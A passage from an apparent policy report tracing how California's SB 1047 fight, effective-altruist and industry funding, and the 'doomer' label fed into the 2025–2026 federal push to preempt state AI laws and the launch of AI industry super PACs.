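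The hiring dates point to a slower response. Perault joined in November 2024, weeks after the veto, but he said the July agenda attracted him to the job. The firm hired Kevin McKinley to lead its state policy work only around September 2025, a year after the California fight ended. McCune also admitted that the moratorium's supporters "were just not organized" when it failed in Congress that summer. He had some reason to say so, since he was leading into his case for Leading the Future. Even so, his remark is hard to reconcile with a claim that the campaign against SB 1047 left behind a working national organization.

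Perault best explained why the bill's narrow scope never satisfied a16z. He said people often tell him not to worry about a proposal because it "just applies to three or five companies." The firm sees that as the problem, because it invests in startups that it hopes will reach the frontier and objects to any policy that assumes only a few giants will ever be there. It had a similar complaint about the voluntary safety commitments that a handful of large companies negotiated with the White House in 2023 without startups present. Wiener offered the bill's $100 million cost threshold as proof that small companies were safe, but the threshold could not resolve this objection.

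### What the funding claim gets right

McCune's remark about ten years of effective altruist money refers to real grants, many of which reporters had documented before SB 1047. The Politico investigation, published on 13 October 2023, found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped create in 2022. Fellows worked for three senators leading the Senate's AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and for Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licenses for companies developing advanced AI.

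The grants to think tanks were much larger. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $55 million before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021. In spring 2023, RAND received $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity. Alstott wrote a licensing proposal that April and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members. When he sent it to a network of policy groups, he asked them to keep it and its authorship off the public internet. A RAND spokesperson said this was because the draft was not final. In October 2023, RAND's head, Jason Matheny, told colleagues that its analyses had "informed" a coming executive action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

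Open Philanthropy also gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022, and the center's advocacy arm later co-sponsored SB 1047. The claim that a small group of donors with strong views on AI catastrophe had helped pay for the work behind the bill was correct.

McCune went further, saying that these donors' spending "dwarfed" the industry's. That may be true of AI policy alone over a full decade, but a16z's own figures make it doubtful overall. The firm put almost $50 million into election committees in about seven months, roughly half of what the Georgetown center received over several years. The money was also used differently. Georgetown and RAND employ researchers who publish work that critics can check, and both said that donors did not control their conclusions, while Fairshake paid for campaigns against members of Congress.

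The critics quoted in the Politico report mostly wanted more regulation. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. They also thought licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Open Philanthropy. Lazzaro (2023) reported the findings to a business audience days later. Investors later used the same facts to argue for fewer rules, which the original critics had not proposed.

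Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, answered that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophic risk, and that rules on frontier models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, not smaller ones. Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, promised to put any returns from that investment into his philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said his program did not select fellows for their beliefs about AI risk. A document Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 partly contradicts him. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity.

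### How "doomer" works as an argument

In the summer of 2024, opponents used the "doomer" label and the funding claim against SB 1047's backers. The clearest example is Dean Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, the Pirate Wires essay that Chau quoted in his newsletter. Ball, a policy analyst who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan the following year, wrote that when ChatGPT appeared, "doomers" drawn from and funded by effective altruists led almost all the groups working on AI policy. He traced the Center for AI Safety's grants and its role in drafting the bill. He also linked Wiener to effective altruism through housing policy, since Open Philanthropy had funded the campaign for more homebuilding that Wiener championed.

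Ball also raised a more ordinary conflict of interest. While Dan Hendrycks was helping to draft the bill, he co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services if the bill passed. After Pirate Wires reported the connection, Hendrycks announced that he would divest. Ball's point was fair because it concerned a specific person who stood to gain from a specific law.

Ball also made substantive objections. Besides the familiar complaint about liability for other people's misuse, he argued that state guidelines would probably be impossible for open source developers to follow. The merits of these objections don't depend on Open Philanthropy. But most of the essay is about why Wiener favored this group, which has no bearing on whether the audits or shutdown rules were sensible.

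A legislator weighing SB 1047 had to decide whether yearly audits were worth their cost, whether $100 million was the right threshold, and whether "unreasonable risk" was clear enough to enforce. The "doomer" label shifts attention from these questions to easier ones about what the bill's authors believe and who pays them. It also links moderate proposals to extreme ones. Andreessen's 2023 essay described a movement whose demands ran from bans on AI development to military strikes on data centers. A senator who wants a safety report can then seem to belong with people who want airstrikes, even though someone can worry about a cyberattack that does $500 million in damage without believing AI will cause human extinction.

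When an expert asks lawmakers to trust a forecast they cannot check, it is reasonable to ask who pays the expert, and much of the case for SB 1047 rested on forecasts. The question matters less for the text of a bill, which anyone can read. It also applies to both sides. Andreessen wrote in a 2023 essay that people who drew salaries for studying AI risk were probably "bootleggers," meaning people who support regulation because they profit from it, while his own firm was investing in AI companies. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of the essay, followed one of its links to supposed examples and reached a Stanford project that, he wrote, had found many benefits from AI as well as dangers.

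Some people labeled doomers reject the label. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, interviewed Perault in 2025 for *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. He noted that many AI safety supporters took AI's benefits seriously before the technology worked, and share a16z's libertarian politics and its fear of concentrated power. He thought the disagreements were mostly empirical, about how powerful AI will become, how soon, and whether more than a few companies can compete at the frontier. His account describes the dispute over SB 1047 better than "doomers" against "accelerationists" does. Labenz disclosed that a16z had recently bought the network that distributes his show.

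### Sacks, Anthropic and the "state regulatory frenzy"

The "doomer" label entered the White House with David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and crypto. He first used it to make a testable claim. In August 2025, Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported him saying that "Doomer narratives were wrong," because five American companies were competing closely and no model had pulled ahead. He conceded that this could change.

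Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, had published an essay called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, in which he compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature." *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported on 14 October that Sacks had accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy," meaning an attempt to bend rules to serve the companies they are supposed to control. He also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem." Sacks was repeating Andreessen's bootlegger argument from 2023, but he named a company and added a complaint about state regulation.

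Sacks had some basis for the charge. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047, in September, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed the moratorium. The company also shared backers with the safety movement. Moskovitz invested in it in 2021, an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board in 2023, and its president, Daniela Amodei, was married to Open Philanthropy's former chief executive. But Anthropic was not "principally responsible." It withheld support from SB 1047 until Wiener amended the bill, and even then did not explicitly endorse it. If shared donors had dictated Anthropic's position, it would probably have backed the Center for AI Safety's bill from the start.

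The number of bills supports the same conclusion. a16z counted more than 600 in June 2024, before Anthropic had backed any prominent one, and many dealt with deepfakes, hiring and other subjects far from catastrophic risk. The claim of harm to startups also fits SB 53 poorly, since the bill reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Clark opposed federal licensing in 2023 because, he said, it "looks like picking winners," which would be an odd position if Anthropic were seeking protection from competitors.

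Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The following week, Amodei issued a statement, quoted by Market Briefs, that described the company's aim as "speaking honestly about risks and benefits." By then the quarrel had drawn in Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder and a major Democratic donor, 404 Media reported. The fight was as much about state rules as federal ones, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025).

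In November, Sacks extended the argument from one company to public opinion, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI (Roytburg, 2025). He drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who has tracked grants to AI safety groups. In January 2026, he warned that a doomer mindset could cause the United States to lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026).

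The grants are real, but they do not explain the distrust. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to human relationships. If donors had manufactured the public's fears, people should share the donors' fear of existential risk. Seismic has no obvious motive to understate support for its cause, except perhaps to show that more work remains. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported the finding in April 2026 and said the movement's donors had spent most of the previous decade persuading elite institutions.

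### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI pursued the question of funding through the courts. Elon Musk had sued the company, claiming that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission, and its lawyers used the case to demand documents from nonprofits that had criticized it. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the youth-founded group Encode, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home during dinner. The subpoena sought his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had been campaigning for SB 53 at the time. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and suggest that Musk was behind them.

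Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode's brief supporting Musk's side raised reasonable questions about who was funding the group and whether it was coordinating with him. Encode said Musk did not fund it. Kwon's reply explains the subpoena itself, since outside groups that take a position in a lawsuit can expect some scrutiny, but it accounts less well for a request for messages with state legislators. It also does not fit The Midas Project, a small watchdog group that had filed no such brief. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had asked for the group's communications with journalists and congressional offices about the company's restructuring. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

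Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety when its advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and Encode was also a co-sponsor. The subpoenas therefore reached people involved in the 2024 fight, although OpenAI said it sent them because of Musk, who had supported the bill. The subpoenas are better evidence of hostility between OpenAI and its critics, much of it over the company's restructuring, than of a grudge about one bill.

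### Paid creators

In 2026, the argument about money turned to social media. The Inquirer reported that AI safety groups were paying popular video creators to cover the dangers of advanced AI. The YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had drawn just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One of its paid collaborations with a creator received 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of Hank Green's science program SciShow received 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects and said it planned to spend $100,000 a month. A fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60 percent of their output for eight weeks to AI's effects on society, which could include jobs as well as catastrophe.

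To industry critics, this looked like the manufactured alarm Sacks had described. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump accused "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed "doomers" for inflammatory rhetoric after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. An account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on extinction from AI. Lehane's accusation went well beyond Andreessen's in 2023, since it held people who warned of the risk responsible for violence.

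Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said the payments were meant to close a "massive awareness gap" with the public. Green said he leaned toward thinking the idea that AI would kill people was "silly", and that he wanted his viewers to hear a range of opinions. Such sponsorship is ordinary advertising when creators disclose it, but it weakens any claim that the videos show a spontaneous change in public opinion.

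Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized the company's safety practices, denied that safety advocates were raising the alarm to help AI companies. He worried instead that many were "too cozy" with the companies to propose rules that would hurt them. Merve Hickok, head of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability, blamed money on both sides for polarizing the field. She said policymakers now treated AI safety as something to embrace or resist, while civil rights needed more of their attention.

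## Did SB 1047 lead to the federal push to block state AI laws?

Opponents of state AI rules were already asking Congress to override them shortly before SB 1047 was introduced. On 21 January 2024, seventeen days before Wiener introduced the bill, The Hill published *State and local meddling threatens to undermine the AI revolution*, a column by Adam Thierer attacking state AI proposals. Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, which later joined the coalition asking Newsom for a veto. He cited a trade association's count that state AI bills had risen 440 percent between September 2022 and September 2023.

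A day later, Thierer asked Congress to preempt most state and local AI rules in *We Need Federal Preemption of State & Local AI Regulation* (2024), a post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front. He singled out New York and California, but blamed the sum of all the rules for a "death-by-a-thousand-cuts." He may have known that a California bill was coming, because Wiener's office had been consulting the industry since the fall of 2023, but his stated complaint was about the number of rules.

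### The "learning period"

Four months later, on 29 May, Thierer published a post proposing a moratorium, a "learning period" during which governments would hold off on new AI rules. He reprinted it in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (Thierer 2024), his written testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. He wrote the post eight days after the California Senate passed SB 1047 and twelve days after Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the first broad state AI law. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*, the Colorado law required risk assessments and disclosure for AI used in areas such as employment, health care and housing.

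Thierer named both the Colorado and California measures. He gave Colorado's more space, partly because Polis had signed it while warning that such laws could "tamper innovation and deter competition." He gave California's one sentence, about "onerous restrictions" on frontier models and a new bureaucracy to run them. He opened by citing the more than 700 state and federal proposals, and he urged speed because of the race with China.

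The moratorium Thierer described would have blocked licensing schemes, open-ended liability for algorithms and any new general-purpose AI regulator. It would also have preempted state rules that interfered with a national market. Existing civil rights and consumer protection law would have stayed in force, and states would have kept control of areas such as education, insurance and law enforcement. As precedents, Thierer cited Congress's 1998 ban on discriminatory state taxes on internet commerce and its 2004 restriction on federal safety regulation of commercial human spaceflight. He also quoted a November 2020 memo in which the first Trump administration told agencies that refraining from new AI regulation might be appropriate.

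The 2024 proposal would have restricted the federal government as well as the states, because Thierer objected just as strongly to President Biden's executive order on AI. In 2025, Congress took up only the part about the states, since Republicans now controlled the federal government and no longer needed protection from it. The election explains that change much better than events in California do.

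By September 2024, SB 1047 had become a leading example for people who wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2024) began with the bill, which the legislature had just passed, and claimed it would "effectively crush AI innovation." The piece also cited an Illinois law on AI in hiring and asked Congress to preempt both kinds of measure, as it had done with internet taxes.

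### What the companies asked for

After Trump took office, the White House invited proposals for an AI Action Plan and received more than 8,700. Google asked the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development," TechTarget reported. No state had enacted a frontier model law by March 2025, and SB 1047 was the only such bill a legislature had passed. Google wanted protection from a kind of rule that existed only because of SB 1047 and the bills that copied it.

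OpenAI made its request on 13 March in a submission from Lehane (2025), which argued that China gained from "American AI companies having to comply with overly burdensome state laws." *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) noted that the company used the same argument to seek relief from copyright law. This suggests that OpenAI had found a justification that suited the new administration for several things it already wanted. One of them, replacing the patchwork of state laws with federal rules, dated from the SB 1047 fight. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) reported that more than 781 AI bills were pending in state legislatures and predicted that preemption would become the year's most important AI policy debate.

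### The ten-year clause

The clearest written link between SB 1047 and the moratorium is a filing of 3 April 2025 to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) said a moratorium should "at a minimum" stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models, and gave SB 1047 as his example. He wrote that although Newsom had vetoed the bill, it was the sort of threat to innovation beyond a state's borders that was "ripe for preemption or a moratorium." He warned that legislators in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts had introduced similar measures.

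But SB 1047 appears late in Thierer's filing. His first evidence is that legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills by the end of March, compared with 743 in all of 2024. More than 30 were pending in California and over 100 in New York. (Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* puts the 2024 figure at nearly 700.) Thierer also wanted the moratorium to cover discrimination laws like Colorado's, which he compared to European regulation. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, had made a similar comparison in March, saying the United States should not "regulate like Europe or California regulates." Guthrie was objecting to a whole approach to regulation, of which SB 1047 was one example.

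In May, Guthrie's committee put a moratorium into H.R. 1, the budget bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. Section 43201, quoted in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban covered only rules that specifically targeted AI, so general laws would still have applied to it, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025).

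The R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* and Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* trace the proposed moratorium to Thierer's 2024 post. He testified for it at a subcommittee hearing the week the House passed the bill containing it. In his prepared testimony to House Energy and Commerce, he gave two reasons for the moratorium, state overreach and the race with China (Thierer).

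The clause went far beyond the minimum in Thierer's April filing. Automated decision systems include software that screens job applicants or tenants. Colorado's law regulates that kind of software, which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

### The Senate's changes and the 99 to 1 vote

Senate Republicans could not reuse the House clause as written because they were moving the budget bill through reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass a bill but restricts its contents to taxing and spending. Ted Cruz, the Texas senator who led the effort, therefore tied the moratorium to funding. According to an opinion piece on Fox News, the new version would restrict broadband funds for states that did not "fall in line."

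By June, advocates of the moratorium had newer examples than SB 1047. In the R Street Institute's *Senate one step closer to passing 10-year halt on state AI regulation*, Thierer called Colorado's law and New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature had just passed, "prime examples of costly mandates" that the moratorium could cover. The RAISE Act was a successor to SB 1047, but Colorado's law had no connection to it.

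At the end of June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had objected to the provision. The deal would have cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses. Blackburn abandoned it about a day later, saying the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, 2025). Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Cruz himself voted for removal, so the moratorium's supporters had evidently given up, and the margin greatly overstates how many senators opposed the idea.

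### Why the moratorium failed

In a16z's September 2025 podcast, McCune put much of the blame for the provision's failure on the budget procedure. He said no AI provision could have won Democratic votes for a bill full of Republican tax policy, so one or two Republican senators were enough to defeat the provision. He also blamed "the doomer crowd or the safety crowd" for using its "tentacles" to kill it and for recruiting other industries to help.

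McCune was right about the arithmetic, but his account of the opposition gives AI safety supporters too much credit. State attorneys general and privacy groups objected to the clause, as did more than 260 state legislators, who called it "reckless," according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. An open letter against it drew more than 140 signatories, from universities to labor unions. These groups had their own reasons to object. A state attorney general, for example, might resent losing the power to enforce state law even without fearing an AI catastrophe.

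Blackburn also had her own reasons. Her state is home to much of the American music business, and in 2024 it enacted a law against AI imitations of singers' voices. In her statement she mentioned children, artists and conservatives, but not catastrophic risk. Child-safety groups and populist Republicans who distrusted large technology companies could agree with her without having any opinion of SB 1047.

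These people came together because the clause was so broad. A ban limited to frontier model rules would have given a children's advocate little reason to call a senator. Opponents also had a ready answer to the argument that state laws would create a patchwork. According to the essay on Schneier's blog, makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already deal with state regulation, and those rules have protected consumers.

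With the moratorium gone, state legislators resumed work on frontier models. In *The State of State AI Law*, a Carnegie Endowment article published nine days after the vote, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) identified three significant bills: SB 53, which Wiener had just expanded; the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had passed; and a Michigan bill introduced by Sarah Lightner, a Republican. They wrote that much of the debate over state frontier rules "stems from the controversy over SB-1047," and that the new bills relied on transparency partly because SB 1047's liability provisions had caused so much trouble. SB 1047 therefore influenced the federal push indirectly, by leading to milder state bills that Congress could later try to preempt.

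### The defense bill and the December order

Before Congress tried again, the administration proposed withholding some broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws in its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. In a speech introducing the plan, Trump asked for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states."

In September, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" In his testimony, Adam Thierer (2025) recommended that Congress first preempt state rules on frontier labs and models, then state rules on algorithmic discrimination. He argued that one state's frontier rules would burden developers everywhere, and that state officials lacked the technical expertise and classified intelligence to judge national security risks. He also quoted three Democratic governors who worried about a patchwork of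 state laws, including Polis, who had endorsed a moratorium on laws like the one he had signed.

Two months later, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which often carries unrelated measures. Trump supported the attempt in a post that accused states of trying to write "DEI ideology" into AI models, demanded one federal standard in place of "50 State Regulatory Regimes," and warned that China would otherwise catch up. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the language a poison pill. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan that the provision had nothing to do with defense.

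By then, according to the policy analyst Anton Leicht's essay *The Night Before Preemption*, the opposition stretched from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Leicht thought time was against preemption's supporters because AI was unpopular, an election year was close, and no politician would want an opponent's ad to show a vote against child-safety laws. Leading the Future was spending $10 million on a three-week campaign to get preemption through.

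The attempt to pass a federal law blocking state AI laws failed. *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI*, published on 4 December 2025 in Reason, a libertarian magazine that favored preemption, already described such a law as increasingly unlikely. Like most advocates of preemption, Reason supported its case with numbers, citing about 100 AI measures passed in 38 states.

On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband funds. Leicht had read an earlier draft of the order as a way to frighten Congress into legislating, since a president cannot repeal state laws. Just before the signing, the National Law Review pointed out that OpenAI had acknowledged a constitutional limit on federal preemption in a footnote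 to its March submission.

The order mainly affected Colorado. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts that Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's AI law. Before any court had ruled, Polis signed a weaker replacement on 14 May 2026 that mostly requires companies to give notice. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a policy statement that treated a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicts with federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission lacked the power to preempt state laws.

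If the administration had mainly wanted to retaliate for SB 1047, its obvious target would have been SB 53, which Wiener also wrote and Newsom had signed the previous fall. Colorado's law, which concerned discrimination, appears to have been a better target for an administration that campaigned against diversity policies.

### The Great American AI Act

The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined two more members of each party in releasing a more detailed proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had argued since at least February 2025 that fifty different sets of state rules would keep new companies out of the market.

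The draft would bar states from regulating AI development for three years and, in exchange, impose federal safety duties on the largest developers. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the ban covered laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model but not laws on how people use or deploy one. A document from Trahan's office listed some of the laws that would be preempted, including a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data and part of another on watermarking. The frontier model laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," though the draft did not distinguish that from preemption. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

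The draft would require large developers to publish a framework for judging whether a model could cause a catastrophe, protecting unreleased models from theft, and responding to safety incidents. The framework would also cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that one might evade human oversight. The draft resembles SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, in several respects.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | Great American AI Act draft (2026) |
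|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train a model | Developer revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| Harm it aims to prevent | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Outside audits | Every year | Twice a year |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per day |

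The audits are the most surprising entry. SB 53 had no audit requirement when Phillips-Robins and Singer compared the state bills in July 2025, because Wiener had retreated to transparency requirements. A year later, a Republican who wanted to preempt state laws proposed requiring audits twice as often as SB 1047 would have. By then, at least in the House, the preemption push was no longer simply an effort to avoid safety rules.

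The draft federal bill did not win over some advocates of AI regulation. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the pro-regulation group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said it would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. Labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). AI safety supporters still disagree about whether a deal of this kind is worth taking.

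In July, the sponsors took out the frontier model provisions and introduced them as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would impose more duties on larger developers, and its sponsors said uniform standards would prevent a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that deploy AI, protect minors and apply their general laws.

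The House has not voted on any of this. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms and will take control in January. In the Lawfare article *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith et al. (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think a federal standard is possible.

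On 19 November Trahan called for a different kind of preemption, "floor preemption," which would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. Even critics of the draft such as Carson might accept that, though courts or an agency would have to decide which laws count as stronger. It would also defeat the purpose of the preemption that Thierer and the companies asked for, because California could still write the toughest rules in the country and developers everywhere would have to follow them.

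### How much of the push came from SB 1047

The reasons advocates gave at the time are the best available evidence of their motives. The table shows which reasons appear in four of their statements. Three of the statements are Thierer's, because he proposed the moratorium and argued for it at almost every stage.

| Statement | SB 1047 | Colorado's law | Number of bills | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
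| Thierer's moratorium post, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Over 700 | No | Yes |
| Thierer's filing to the House, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Over 900 | Yes | Yes |
| Thierer's House testimony, September 2025 | No, but frontier rules come first | Yes | Over 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Trump's post, November 2025 | No | No | No count, but "50 State Regulatory Regimes" | No | Yes |

All of these statements mention China, but the later ones do not mention SB 1047. The mentions of China don't show that it caused the push, because companies and officials cited it for almost everything they wanted in 2025, including relief from copyright law. China also cannot explain why they targeted state laws in particular, while Colorado's law and the number of state bills can.

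The bills that descended from SB 1047 were a tiny part of the roughly one thousand AI bills that legislators had introduced across the country. In 2025, the frontier model measures mentioned by Thierer and by Phillips-Robins and Singer came from five states. Advocates of blocking state laws had good reason to quote the total because it sounded more alarming, but it was also relevant to the clause they supported, which covered hiring software and chatbots as well as frontier models.

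Leicht gives SB 1047 a larger role. He writes that understanding AI policy requires looking back at the California debate, where an unlikely opposition "assembled and stuck together." R Street, a16z, Google and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and all asked for federal preemption afterward, which partly supports his account. But Thierer wanted preemption before the bill existed, and OpenAI and Google would have had reason to dislike state rules even without SB 1047. And McCune admitted that the industry was poorly organized in the summer of 2025. The alliance Leicht describes seems to have re-formed around preemption after the moratorium failed, using relationships that dated partly from 2024.

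Without SB 1047, Congress would probably still have debated a moratorium in 2025. Thierer had argued for preemption, Colorado had enacted its law, the number of state bills was rising, and the 2024 election had given opponents of regulation a sympathetic Congress and president. SB 1047's main effects were to make frontier model rules the top target for preemption in Google's submission and Thierer's filings, and to inspire the state laws that the FRONTIER Act would replace. Other state bills, especially Colorado's, explain why the moratorium was so broad and were the basis for most of its supporters' argument.

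## Why did AI investors and executives create super PACs in 2025?

On 25 August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate dropped the moratorium, a group of AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future with promises of more than $100 million. Their press release, published by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), lists as supporters a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. They promised to help candidates who shared their agenda and oppose those who did not, and wanted the network to become "the political and policy center of gravity for the AI industry." They objected to policies that would "stifle innovation" or help China take the lead, but the release does not mention SB 1047 or the moratorium.

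The founders planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Legislators in the first three states had introduced frontier model bills that year. New York's governor had not yet decided whether to sign the RAISE Act, and California's legislature was still considering SB 53, so the founders were probably thinking about the next state fights as well as the federal one they had just lost.

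Two political consultants, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, run the network. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital firm that works for Republicans. Vlasto worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. He is also a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*).

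### Whose money it was

Leading the Future collects most of the money and passes much of it to two affiliates, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In the second quarter of 2026 it sent $10 million to each and had $31.5 million left, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Its federal filings show much less. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the super PACs' total for the year at $50.8 million. The difference could come from unpaid pledges or from gifts to the network's nonprofit arm, which does not have to name its donors.

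By December 2026, the super PACs had raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's finance tracker, *Leading the Future*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, a16z's founders, had given $25 million each, and the Brockmans had given $25 million together. The four supplied about 93 percent of the money, so explaining the network mostly means explaining why they funded it.

The nonprofit arm, Build American AI, appeared in October 2025. It planned to spend eight figures on advertising by the following spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Its ads would promote federal rules over state ones, and it seemed ready to target politicians who wanted states to regulate AI. A year later, the network added Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who support data centers. That cause is unrelated to SB 1047, which suggests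 that the donors' interests were broader than frontier model rules.

### Meta's committees for state races

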